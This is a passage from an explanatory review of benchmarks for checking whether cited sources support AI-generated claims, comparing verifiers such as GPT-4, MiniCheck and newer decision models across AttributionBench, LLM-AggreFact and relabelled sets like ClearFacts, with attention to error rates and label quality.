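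On average, GPT-4 with reasoning and the T5 model separate supported from unsupported claims equally well. Both have an acceptance gap J of 0.52, and their average macro-F1 scores are close. Despite these similar scores, they would behave very differently in use. On AttrEval-GenSearch, where people found half of the claims supported, the T5 model would label 32% as supported, GPT-4 with reasoning 49%, and GPT-4 without reasoning 63%. GPT-4 with reasoning comes close to the human figure because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out on that dataset.

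The smaller sets give only rough rates. With 84 unsupported claims in LFQA, GPT-4's 30% has a margin of about ten points either way.

ExpertQA is by far the hardest set, probably partly because its questions are specialist ones. GPT-4's J there is 0.18 without reasoning and 0.20 with it, not far above guessing, and no verifier in the paper reaches a macro-F1 of 62. There is only weak support for Li and colleagues' suggestion that long evidence makes Stanford-GenSearch and HAGRID harder than AttributedQA. By their own count, HAGRID's passages are about as long as AttributedQA's. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) found that Stanford-GenSearch had the shortest evidence of the four in-distribution test sets, at 82 words on average.

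### Reasoning, stricter prompts and extra context

Asking GPT-4 to reason first lowers its false-positive rate and raises its false-negative rate on all seven datasets. J improves from 0.27 to 0.44 on Stanford-GenSearch and from 0.45 to 0.61 on LFQA, and improves a little on HAGRID. On the other four datasets J changes by less than 0.03, so reasoning there mostly makes GPT-4 stricter without making it better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones.

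Rewording the prompt had a similar effect. Li and colleagues tried three longer prompts on GPT-3.5 with reasoning, each adding to the last:

- The first told the model to break the claim and the reference into their components before comparing them.
- The second added a strict rule that any component without direct and explicit support makes the whole claim unsupported, and warned against reading too much into the reference.
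- The third added that the model should make modest inferences and not be too strict about vague wording.

Accuracy and F1 rose only slightly over the seven test sets, but the ratio of false positives to false negatives changed. Li and colleagues conclude that prompt changes essentially trade one error for the other. Moving the threshold of a verifier that gives scores makes the same trade, but nobody can tell in advance how much a new sentence in the prompt will shift the balance. The third prompt also let the model accept a claim if the reference offers a "thematic context" for it, which is looser than the full support the labels require.

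The other AttributionBench experiment gave GPT-3.5 more context: the user's question, the complete answer that the claim came from, or both. This didn't improve its judgments, and some combinations made them worse, even though the AIS standard judges a sentence by its meaning in context and the human annotators usually had that context. When GPT-3.5 saw the question, it tended to judge whether the answer was useful, although the prompt told it to judge the claim alone. Suppose someone asks when the Harlow Bridge closed, and the answer says that it opened in 1931 and cites the local history page. GPT-3.5 would often call that sentence unsupported because it doesn't answer the question, even though the page supports it.

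This finding comes from one model from late 2023, and a stronger model might well be unaffected by the distraction. A sentence such as "He was 25 years old" still can't be checked without knowing who "he" is. Rewriting the claim to stand alone would avoid both problems, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

### What training on the benchmark changed

Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning on AttributionBench's 13,322 training claims raised macro-F1 by an average of 9.0 points on the four in-distribution sets and 4.6 points on the three held-out sets, though both averages should be interpreted with some care.

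The smallest model, a 770-million-parameter FLAN-T5, had the largest in-distribution gain from training, from 57.3 to 73.8. Before training it rejected about 95% of the supported claims in ExpertQA and LFQA, so part of what it learned was to label claims as supported at all. GPT-3.5 gained 11.5 points. Its false-positive rate on Stanford-GenSearch fell from 61% to 13%, while its false-negative rate rose from 8% to 23%. Training helped much less on ExpertQA, where the best score is still only 61.8.

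The held-out average includes two FLAN-T5 models for which the paper prints identical figures before and after fine-tuning, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. The other six models gained 5.3 points on average. Most of the gain comes from BEGIN, where scores rose by 9.9 points, compared with 2.5 on AttrEval-GenSearch and 1.0 on HAGRID.

On HAGRID, training made some verifiers accept more unsupported claims. The share accepted rose from 43% to 53% for FLAN-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, and from 29% to 37% for the T5 entailment model. Verifiers seem to learn the standard of support used in their training datasets, which can be wrong for other datasets.

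After training, FLAN-UL2 and the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 tied for the best in-distribution average, at 78.5. GPT-3.5 scored 77.7 in-distribution and 81.9 on the held-out sets. Li and colleagues round this to "around 80%", the figure most often repeated. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a paper about citations in research agents, still uses it to describe the benchmark. Li and colleagues also read 321 errors by GPT-3.5 with reasoning. They attributed about two-thirds to missed or misread details and about a quarter to annotators having seen information that the model had not.

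### AttrScore and the 85% figure

A year earlier, two of these researchers, Xiang Yue and Huan Sun, had reported a more hopeful result with other colleagues in AttrScore, the study that introduced the labels "contradictory" and "extrapolatory". For one test, they wrote new questions in 12 domains and put them to New Bing, Microsoft's AI search engine. They took the first sentence that answered the question from each response and labelled it themselves against each reference separately, which gave 242 examples.

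The March 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the correct label, out of three, for 85.1% of these examples with no worked examples in the prompt and for 84.3% with three. (The figure in the paper's running text is 81–83%.) ChatGPT scored 55.0%, and the best of the smaller models trained for the paper on repurposed and simulated data scored 75.2%.

Yue and colleagues also made a simulated test set from question-answering datasets, and GPT-4 did far worse on a sample of 500 examples from it, scoring 55.6% and 60.0%. To make a contradiction, they swapped a name in the answer or in the passage. One altered passage credits the biblical phrase "thorn in the flesh" to John the Apostle instead of Paul, so the claim that Paul had the thorn contradicts the passage, although it matches the Bible. Yue and colleagues suspect that models sometimes answer from memory instead of the reference, and an item like this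 would encourage that. Wrong labels explain some of the drop, since only 42 of the 50 examples they checked by hand were labeled correctly.

Models also did worst on contradictions in the New Bing examples. GPT-4's F1 was 45.0 for contradictions, compared with 87.3 for supported claims and 89.6 for claims that go beyond the reference. Models most often labelled contradictions as supported.

AttrEval-GenSearch in AttributionBench is a balanced selection of 162 claims from this New Bing set. A newer version of GPT-4, choosing between two verdicts, was also right on about 85% of them. It accepted 23 of the 81 unsupported claims and rejected 2 of the 81 supported ones. This was the easiest of the seven sets for GPT-4, so the 85% overstates how well it does on the others.

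Yue and colleagues warned that because New Bing runs on GPT-4, GPT-4 was judging answers it had helped write, which might inflate the score. They also thought the set was too small to represent real use. Shared authorship can't fully explain the score, though, because some of ExpertQA's answers also come from GPT-4, and GPT-4 judges those least accurately of all.

### Scores for models from 2024 to 2026

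Few researchers seem to have published AttributionBench scores for newer models. In *Document Attribution*, Rawte, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with a one-line prompt asking whether the reference entails the claim, yes or no. Only their results on the held-out sets are usable, because on three of the four in-distribution sets their GPT-4o figures match, to the decimal, Li and colleagues' figures for RoBERTa, a far smaller model.

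They report the two error rates as shares of each class, so their numbers don't need doubling. But they print them beside Li and colleagues' undoubled numbers, which makes GPT-4o's 42.7 on BEGIN look more than twice as bad as GPT-4's 19.7. Doubling GPT-4's rate gives 39.4, which is close to GPT-4o's.

| Dataset | GPT-4 without reasoning (2023) | GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | 39% / 4% | 43% / 6% |
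| AttrEval-GenSearch | 28% / 2% | 17% / 7% |
| HAGRID | 48% / 6% | 42% / 14% |

GPT-4o rejects somewhat more supported claims on all three sets, and J is higher on only one of them. Rawte and colleagues report that their prompt raised FLAN-UL2's average on these sets from 81.3 to 83.4. But the 83.4 is F1 for the supported class only, while the 81.3 is macro-F1. Li and colleagues' results for the same model average 83.2 when recalculated for the supported class, so the improvement is only 0.2 points.

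In the most recent test, Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 claims, 40 from each in-distribution set. The prompt correctly stated the benchmark's rule, including that partial support is not enough. On AttributedQA, Opus 4.8 agreed with the human labels on 93% of claims and GPT-5.4 on 88%. On ExpertQA, Opus 4.8 agreed with them on 58% and GPT-5.4 on 63%. Across all four sets, Cohen's kappa with the human labels was about 0.47.

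If the 160 claims keep the benchmark's even split, that kappa corresponds to about 74% agreement. GPT-4 with reasoning averaged 74% on the same four sets in the 2023–24 experiments. The sample is small, so the newer models could be several points better, but a large improvement in general ability has not produced a large improvement here. The two models agree with each other far more than with people, at a kappa of 0.83. They may make the same mistakes, or some of the human labels may be wrong, and this comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

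Ding and colleagues don't separate false positives from false negatives, so the newest false-positive rates available for AttributionBench seem to be GPT-4o's. It is unclear whether the 2026 models are as lenient on these datasets as GPT-4 was.

They also had Opus 4.8 give each claim a support score between 0 and 1, and compared it with cheaper verifiers. The table shows ROC AUC times 100. BERTScore, in the last column, measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning, not whether one text supports the other.

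| Dataset | Opus 4.8 | MiniCheck | AlignScore | RoBERTa entailment model | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 91.8 | 88.4 | 90.1 | 90.4 | 69.2 |
| LFQA | 87.8 | 85.2 | 81.1 | 53.1 | 90.9 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 79.4 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 82.2 | 83.8 |
| ExpertQA | 73.1 | 57.7 | 59.6 | 56.5 | 56.9 |

Opus 4.8 is the only verifier that does much better than chance on ExpertQA, which is the clearest sign of progress in these results. The comparison isn't quite even, because Opus 4.8 scored a sample of 120 claims per set while the others scored every claim. It was also given only the first 1,500 characters of the evidence, which would cut off part of a typical LFQA source. 15% of its replies contained no usable score, and giving those claims a neutral 0.5 lowers its AUC by two or three points on each set.

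The RoBERTa model is among the best on AttributedQA but at chance on LFQA, where BERTScore does best. Ding and colleagues tested picking the scorer with the highest average on three of the four sets and using it on the fourth. On average, its AUC was 17 points below that of the best cheap scorer for the fourth set. Using MiniCheck everywhere would have reduced the gap to 4 points, but a developer would need results from all four sets to know that. They advise labeling a sample of one's own claims by hand and using it to choose the verifier. This is still necessary with Opus 4.8 available, since cheaper scorers beat it on two of the four sets.

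## LLM-AggreFact: MiniCheck, AlignScore and large models compared

MiniCheck, the cheap scorer that held up best across datasets in Ding and colleagues' comparison, came out in 2024 with a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. The benchmark covers more kinds of text than AttributionBench. Because developers have kept adding scores to its public leaderboard, it has an unusually long run of comparable results, from 2022 entailment models to commercial products from November 2026.

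### Ten datasets and a fixed threshold

The MiniCheck team built LLM-AggreFact from ten existing datasets in which people had labelled whether a document supports a claim. They left out datasets with planted errors. Models wrote the claims in nine of the ten, and the claims in the tenth, WiCE, are sentences from Wikipedia.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) counts the labels in each test set. The table lists these counts with the balanced accuracy that *MiniCheck* measured for four verifiers in 2024.

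| Dataset | Text to check | Supported | Unsupported | T5 entailment model | AlignScore | MiniCheck | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | news summaries of several sentences | 501 | 57 | 54.6 | 52.4 | 69.9 | 66.7 |
| AggreFact-XSum | one-sentence news summaries | 285 | 273 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | summaries of interviews | 554 | 172 | 59.1 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 71.4 |
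| TofuEval-MeetingBank | summaries of meetings | 622 | 150 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 111 | 247 | 55.3 | 66.0 | 72.2 | 80.4 |
| REVEAL | steps in a model's written reasoning | 400 | 1,310 | 87.2 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| ClaimVerify | answers by AI search engines | 789 | 299 | 59.5 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 67.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT | single facts from chatbot answers | 376 | 1,190 | 69.0 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 79.9 |
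| ExpertQA | answers to experts' questions | 2,971 | 731 | 55.6 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 59.2 |
| LFQA | paragraph-length answers | 1,121 | 790 | 61.8 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 83.1 |
| Average | | | | 61.0 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 75.3 |

ClaimVerify draws on the same study of AI search engines as Stanford-GenSearch in AttributionBench, and both benchmarks include ExpertQA and LFQA.

In LLM-AggreFact, a claim counts as supported only if one document supports all of it. If a sentence about the Harlow Bridge cited one page for the date and another for the cost, ALCE would join the pages and accept the sentence, but a verifier following LLM-AggreFact's rule would reject it. The MiniCheck team say that none of their datasets needed documents to be joined, so the benchmark doesn't test whether verifiers can combine evidence from several documents.

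Every verifier uses the midpoint of its score range as the threshold, usually 0.5, because the aim is to measure how it would do on new data without tuning. Most verifiers give scores near 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold matter little. The overall score is the plain average of the balanced accuracy on each dataset.

### How the team made MiniCheck's training data

Older entailment datasets contain few claims that combine several facts, and few whose evidence is spread over several sentences. The MiniCheck team therefore had language models write examples with both features. The Harlow Bridge claim, "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931 and cost £2 million", would go through these steps (the generated sentences are invented):

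1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into two facts, the opening date and the cost.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together. For the date, they could be "The bridge opened in the same month as the railway station" and "The railway station opened in May 1931". For the cost, they could be "The bridge cost twice as much as the town hall" and "The town hall cost £1 million".
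3. GPT-4 writes a document that works in all four sentences in its own words, under an instruction not to state the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document from only three of the sentences, leaving out the town hall's price. A reader can no longer work out what the bridge cost. GPT-4 checks that the cost doesn't follow from the remaining sentence and the other fact, and the team keep the document only if it passes.
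5. The team pair each document with every claim that the facts can form: the date alone, the cost alone, and both together.

The full document supports all three claims. Without the town hall's price, it supports only the claim that gives the date alone. Any one of four sentences can be left out, so this claim can produce 15 examples, 7 supported and 8 unsupported. The same claim appears with both labels, paired with nearly identical documents, so a model can't learn to answer by counting shared words.

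A second method starts from human-written documents, because machine-written ones may differ from those a verifier checks in practice. It splits a document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarizes each part in a sentence. The method then deletes one sentence at a time from the part and uses an entailment check to find which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. It also pairs each summary with the other two parts, which may support some of it in different words.

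The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. The team added 21,000 examples from ANLI that earlier entailment models had got wrong, for a total of 35,000, compared with 4.7 million for AlignScore.

### The 2024 scores

MiniCheck's largest version, a Flan-T5 model with 770 million parameters, averaged 74.7, just below GPT-4 and just above Claude 3 Opus at 74.1. Checking the roughly 13,000 test claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and 24 cents with MiniCheck.

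MiniCheck's lead over the older checkers comes mostly from its training data. The same Flan-T5 model averaged only 61.4 after training on all of ANLI. Training AlignScore further on just the 14,000 synthetic examples raised its average from 70.4 to 72.7.

They also tested rewriting each claim so that it makes sense alone, a step that Li and colleagues had left out. GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in seven of the datasets, but its own average as a verifier stayed at 75.3, and MiniCheck's fell by 0.6 points. The team suggest that a model can often guess what a vague sentence refers to, because the retrieved document is usually about the same thing. Splitting claims into single facts and requiring every fact to pass raised GPT-4's average by 0.3 points at twice the cost, and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4.

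The T5 model's score of 61.0 on LLM-AggreFact is hard to reconcile with its results on AttributionBench, where it separated supported from unsupported claims as well as GPT-4 did with reasoning. Both benchmarks almost certainly tested the same released Google model. On LFQA, which both include, its balanced accuracy was 81% in AttributionBench and 61.8% in LLM-AggreFact. The two teams drew different samples and may have fed long documents to the model differently, but neither paper establishes the cause. Differences in setup can change a model's score on these benchmarks by many points.

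### Why one average misleads

GPT-4 averages 75.3, but its scores range from 59.2 on ExpertQA to 87.8 on REVEAL. ExpertQA is as hard here as in AttributionBench. None of the 18 verifiers in the 2024 comparison scored above 60.0 on it, while 16 scored above 80 on REVEAL.

ExpertQA and REVEAL do little to distinguish good verifiers from poor ones. The four verifiers in the table score within four points of each other on ExpertQA and within three on REVEAL. The T5 model trails GPT-4 by 14 points on average but by less than one on REVEAL, so a developer who tested only on REVEAL would see no reason to pay for GPT-4.

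The ranking of the verifiers also varies by dataset. MiniCheck scores seven points higher than GPT-4 on ClaimVerify, the one of the ten datasets closest to checking a search engine's citations, but eight points lower on WiCE.

Each dataset has equal weight in the average, whatever its size. When the leaderboard opened, the team added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, which has 16,371 test claims, more than the other ten combined, but counts for one eleventh of the average. Wrongly accepting one more of the 57 unsupported claims in AggreFact-CNN lowers a verifier's overall average by 0.08 points, as much as wrongly rejecting about 265 more of RAGTruth's supported claims.

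Weighting the datasets equally is deliberate and reasonable, since RAGTruth would otherwise dominate the average. But the choice can change a score by several points. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) report that one verifier scored 73.3 on their sample when they averaged over datasets and 79.3 when they pooled all the claims.

### The leaderboard from 2024 to November 2026

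LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* announced a new leader, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Bespoke Labs trained this seven-billion-parameter model on synthetic data from Llama 3.1 405B, which it selected using its own unpublished method. The model averaged 77.4 over the eleven datasets, slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company's documentation page, *Bespoke MiniCheck*, claims first place on the leaderboard with that score, but several models have since passed it.

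The next table shows later scores. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) reprint the leaderboard's older rows and add their own scores for HalluGuard and Qwen3. Hobbs and Hinson list the leaders as of 15 November 2026.

| Verifier | Average of 11 | AggreFact-CNN | ClaimVerify | ExpertQA | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 75.9 | 68.1 | 69.0 | 59.6 | 86.5 |
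| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 77.2 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 89.1 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (2024) | 77.4 | 65.5 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 88.0 |
| HalluGuard-4B (2025) | 75.7 | 61.1 | 73.6 | 60.0 | 89.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B (2025) | 76.5 | 67.0 | 75.9 | 59.6 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 77.6 | 69.1 | 73.3 | 60.2 | 90.0 |
| Jev 1.13.0 (2026) | 78.7 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 59.9 | 90.9 |
| Clef, 27B (2026) | 79.0 | 67.3 | 78.6 | 59.0 | 89.6 |
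| nimble-v4-max, 27B (2026) | 79.5 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 60.4 | 89.0 |
| GauntletScore (2026) | 79.5 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 90.6 |

Training a recent model specifically for this task sometimes improves its score only slightly. To make HalluGuard, Bergeron and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 75,360 synthetic examples, which raised its average from 73.8 to 75.7. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred answers in that training set, scored 77.6 without any training for the task.

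Jev, Clef and nimble-v4-max are decision models, a type that several companies released in 2026. A decision model picks one answer from a fixed list and gives a probability for each option, without writing any text. Decision models hold the top five places on the leaderboard and are cheap to run. Checking a thousand claims costs about five cents with Jev and $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, according to do Rosario and Atef.

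Progress since 2024 is smaller than it looks in the table, because RAGTruth is easier than most of the original datasets. Adding it raised Claude 3 Opus's average from 74.1 to 74.8. On the original ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4 against GPT-4's 75.3, and two-thirds of that gain comes from ClaimVerify, WiCE and LFQA. Scores on ExpertQA have changed by about one point in more than two years. Very different systems all score near 60 on it, so its labels may be part of the reason.

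GauntletScore is a commercial product sold by a company that Hobbs and Hinson founded. It splits a claim into parts and runs them through two decision models. Unless both rate the claim as supported with high confidence, it also uses a general frontier model, and it counts a contradiction only if two of the models agree on it. The two decision models alone settled about a fifth of the test claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. Hobbs and Hinson finalized the system before the test, ran every claim once and published the predictions. Others can check the score from these predictions, but they can't rerun the system.

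GauntletScore's tie for first place depends on AggreFact-CNN, where it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries and one of its decision models alone caught 21. Many of the extra catches came from reading a long summary one sentence at a time, which reveals a single wrong detail that judging the whole summary tends to miss. Splitting seems to help when the claim is several sentences long, even though splitting single sentences into facts didn't help GPT-4. Without AggreFact-CNN, GauntletScore would average 79.8 and fall to sixth, behind nimble-v4-max at 80.6 and four other decision models. Its 95% confidence interval on all eleven datasets runs from 78.5 to 80.5, which includes the averages of all five leading decision models, so the ranking among these systems means little.

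A much smaller model also appears to have nearly caught up. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) report 78.1 for a one-billion-parameter model that writes a short rationale before its verdict, and 79.2 for a version with extra training on science and arithmetic. But they trained the model on 24,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development split, after dropping the roughly one-fifth on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label. The model was therefore trained on the same kinds of claims as the test, labelled in the same way, whereas MiniCheck was not.

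Rao and colleagues credit the rationales, because the same model averaged 57.5 when they trained it to give only a verdict. That comparison is weak evidence, because the verdict-only version scored 21.7 on a set of scientific claims, where guessing would score 50. Something probably went wrong in its training or in how its answers were read.

Any recent entry may have been trained on LLM-AggreFact's test labels, which have been public since 2024. Hobbs and Hinson acknowledge that they can't rule this out for their models.

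### Equal averages, opposite errors

Hobbs and Hinson ran each of their three models alone on a sample of 2,992 test claims, 272 from each dataset. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested decision models and GPT-6 Sol, a general OpenAI model, on 2,675 whole responses from RAGTruth. They count a flagged response as a positive, so the table swaps their false-positive and false-negative rates.

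| Verifier | Tested on | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | sample of all 11 datasets | 32.2% | 10.5% | 78.7 |
| Decision model B | same | 33.4% | 11.0% | 77.8 |
| General frontier model | same | 20.5% | 20.3% | 79.6 |
| GauntletScore | same | 22.5% | 17.5% | 80.0 |
| Perplexity's Decider | RAGTruth responses | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7 |
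| Jev | same | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | same | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7 |

Decider and GPT-6 Sol have the same balanced accuracy but make very different errors. Suppose each checks 1,000 responses, of which 900 are clean. Decider would pass 32 of the 100 bad responses and wrongly flag 29 clean ones. GPT-6 Sol would pass 6 bad responses and wrongly flag 259 clean ones, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be mistakes.

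Do Rosario and Atef found the same kind of difference between Jev and GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the development split. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3 and Astra's was 73.8, too close to rank the two, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%.

In all three tests, the general model is stricter than most of the decision models. On AttributionBench, GPT-4 without reasoning was the lenient one. Newer general models may be stricter, but the prompts also differ. Do Rosario and Atef told both of their general models to reject a claim if any important part was missing, wrong or exaggerated.

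Since the two models make different mistakes, Do Rosario and Atef tried combining them. Jev judged every claim, and Astra rejudged those where Jev's probability showed low confidence. This matched Astra's accuracy at about a third of its cost. But sending the same share of claims to Astra at random did just as well, so Jev's confidence did little to identify its mistakes. The combination also accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims, five percentage points more than Astra alone.

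### SEVA and the models without a score

*SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) tests a three-billion-parameter verifier of the same name on ClearFacts, a set of 1,590 claims with corrected labels, and on three smaller sets, but not on LLM-AggreFact. Besides giving a verdict, the model matches phrases in the claim to phrases in the source, reasons through them step by step, reports its confidence and names the type of error, such as a shifted date or a swapped name.

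This detail has not yet led to higher accuracy. SEVA's macro-F1 on ClearFacts is 69.0, about the same as GPT-4o-mini's 69.8 and 12 points below the 81.2 of the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to SEVA's smaller training set, which has about 5,000 examples compared with MiniCheck's 57,000.

They trained the verifier with a form of reinforcement learning that samples eight answers to the same claim and reinforces the better ones. A reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for anything else produced no progress in 350 steps. A reward that put 70% of its weight on the format, the phrase matching and the reasoning raised macro-F1 from 64.9 to 69.0.

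Yuan and colleagues attribute the first failure to nearly all eight answers getting the same score, which leaves nothing to reinforce. But they also report that about 37% of answers earned the reward at the start. If the answers were independent, as their proof assumes, all eight would score the same only about one time in forty. Answers to the same claim probably tend to be right or wrong together, which could produce the uniform scores the researchers saw later in training.

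*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports scores for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini on LLM-AggreFact's datasets, but they aren't comparable with the leaderboard's. It gives GPT-4o 78.8 on ExpertQA, while the leaderboard gives it 59.6. A gap that large probably comes from different labels or a different metric.

There seems to be no published score on the full test split for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest verifier in Ding and colleagues' test. Astra's 73.8 comes from a sample of 495 claims and can't be treated as a full-test score, because Jev scored 73.3 on that sample and 78.7 on the full test, and the sample has only four unsupported claims from RAGTruth. The closest substitute is the 79.6 scored by an unnamed general frontier model in Hobbs and Hinson's sample. With a single prompt and no special training, that model was level with the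 best systems on the leaderboard.

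## Relabelling the benchmarks: when the human label is wrong or debatable

Very different verifiers all score near 60 on ExpertQA, which raises the question of whether its labels are right. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues checked the labels of 14 datasets, including ExpertQA. They collected 1,749 claims, reread some where strong models disagreed with the human label, and found the label wrong or debatable in 276 cases. The paper's unusually high ExpertQA score for GPT-4o is a macro-F1 on the 86 ExpertQA claims left after this cleaning.

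### How models chose the claims for people to read

Eleven of the 14 datasets come from LLM-AggreFact. The other three are SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that need several Wikipedia articles) and CoverBench (claims about tables and other structured data). A language model read each claim without its source and discarded about 42% as too vague to check, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." A second filter dropped another 3% that copied the source almost word for word. The final sample had 876 supported and 873 unsupported claims.

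Each claim took about four minutes to check, so Seo and colleagues used models to decide which ones to read:

1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every claim and wrote out their reasoning. For about 40% of the claims, at least one verdict differed from the human label.
2. GPT-4o-mini then rated the reasoning under three separate prompts. These covered whether the reasoning checked every part of the claim, whether it fitted the verdict, and whether each step was sound. Only 344 claims passed all three.
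3. Two of the paper's authors read each of the 344 claims along with the model's reasoning. They answered whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything in it was debatable.

The two readers counted 117 claims as mislabelled because both found the model's reasoning correct and nothing debatable. They counted 68 as model errors because both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable. They classed the other 159 as ambiguous. The readers agreed on only 52.4% of the claims in the first round, and they rechecked likely mistakes before settling on these counts.

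So in this group, the model was clearly wrong only one time in five. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) similarly estimates that 6% to 21% of the labels in the datasets it examined are wrong. When a model rejected a label with more than 95% confidence, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

### What made the other claims debatable

| Kind of ambiguity | Share of the 159 | Example |
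|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The source describes a fashion photographer named Richardson, and the claim is about Terry Richardson. |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A company calls its tweet a joke and says it meant no offense, and the claim is that it apologized. |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The source lists a phonetic symbol, and the claim is that the language has the Spanish ñ. |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The source gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the claim is "around 198 pounds". |
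| Other | 2.5% | |

The last example hardly seems debatable, since 197.9 is around 198. The right labels for the other three depend on how much a reader may add to what the source says. Someone who follows a citation to the Richardson article would probably accept the claim because the rest of it matches, but a strict annotator could reject it for the missing first name.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), a benchmark of summaries, gives claims that need outside knowledge a separate label. Models without access to that knowledge had trouble identifying these claims. A third label describes them more accurately, but a developer who has to accept or reject a citation must still decide how to treat them.

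### How the scores changed

Seo and colleagues put the 159 ambiguous claims in a set called GrayFacts and the other 1,590, with the 117 labels corrected, in a set called ClearFacts. The table shows macro-F1 for some of the nine verifiers they ranked, with the rank in brackets. None of the prompts contained worked examples.

| Verifier | All 1,749, original labels | ClearFacts | GrayFacts, original labels |
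|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

All nine verifiers gained between 8 and 13 points. The labels are nearly balanced, so macro-F1 is close to accuracy, and we can use it to estimate the sources of o1's gain. About half came from dropping the ambiguous claims and half from the corrections. By the same estimate, o1 agrees with about 110 of the 117 corrected labels and MiniCheck with about 90, which explains much of MiniCheck's fall to fifth place.

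### Most corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported"

Seo and colleagues don't say how many of their 117 corrections went in each direction, but their label counts allow an estimate of the limits. The number of supported claims rose from 876 to 897 or 898 (the published counts are off by one), and removing ambiguous claims could not have raised it. The corrections must therefore have moved at least 21 more claims into "supported" than out of it, which means at least 69 went from unsupported to supported and at most 48 went the other way.

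The actual number of corrections toward "supported" is probably higher. o1 accepted 136 of the 159 ambiguous claims but almost never matched their original labels, so most of those labels must have been "unsupported". Combining this with the counts gives an estimate of roughly 70 to 90.

The original benchmark counted a false positive whenever a verifier correctly accepted one of these claims. On this sample, a verifier that judged every claim correctly would have had a false-positive rate of 8% to 10% against the original labels, before counting the ambiguous claims.

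The problem is worst in AggreFact-CNN, the set of news summaries that decided first place on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. The sample had 47 summaries labelled unsupported, and ClearFacts has 21 with that label. At most 12 of the others were ambiguous, so at least 14 of the 47 were supported.

ClearFacts therefore gives a better estimate of false-positive rates, although few papers report them. MiniCheck 7B's F1 scores for the two labels imply that it accepts about 15% of the unsupported claims and rejects just over 21% of the supported ones. The small SEVA verifier makes more errors of both kinds. Yuan and colleagues report that after reinforcement learning, the share of unsupported claims it accepted fell from 38.5% to 25.4%, but the share of supported claims it rejected rose from 31.8% to 35.9%.

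### What reading only the disagreements misses

Nobody reread the other 1,405 claims. For about 1,050 of them, all four models agreed with the label. If one of those labels is wrong, the error is still in ClearFacts, and any later model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

Models tend to share mistakes. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts, but would agree on only about 75% if their errors were independent. To agree that often, they must both contradict the label on about 7% of the claims. Some of those will be shared model errors and others will be remaining label errors. On GrayFacts, their agreement falls to 69.2%.

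The method is also more likely to find wrong "unsupported" labels than wrong "supported" ones. The prompt instructed the four models to accept a claim if the source strongly implied it, even without explicit support. This lenient instruction will make models disagree with more "unsupported" labels than "supported" ones, so a wrong "supported" label was less likely to reach a human reader. The corrections are good evidence that many "unsupported" labels are wrong, but they don't establish which way the labels err overall.

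The readers also saw a model's argument against the original label before deciding, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT. This may have biased the new labels toward the models' judgments, especially on close calls.

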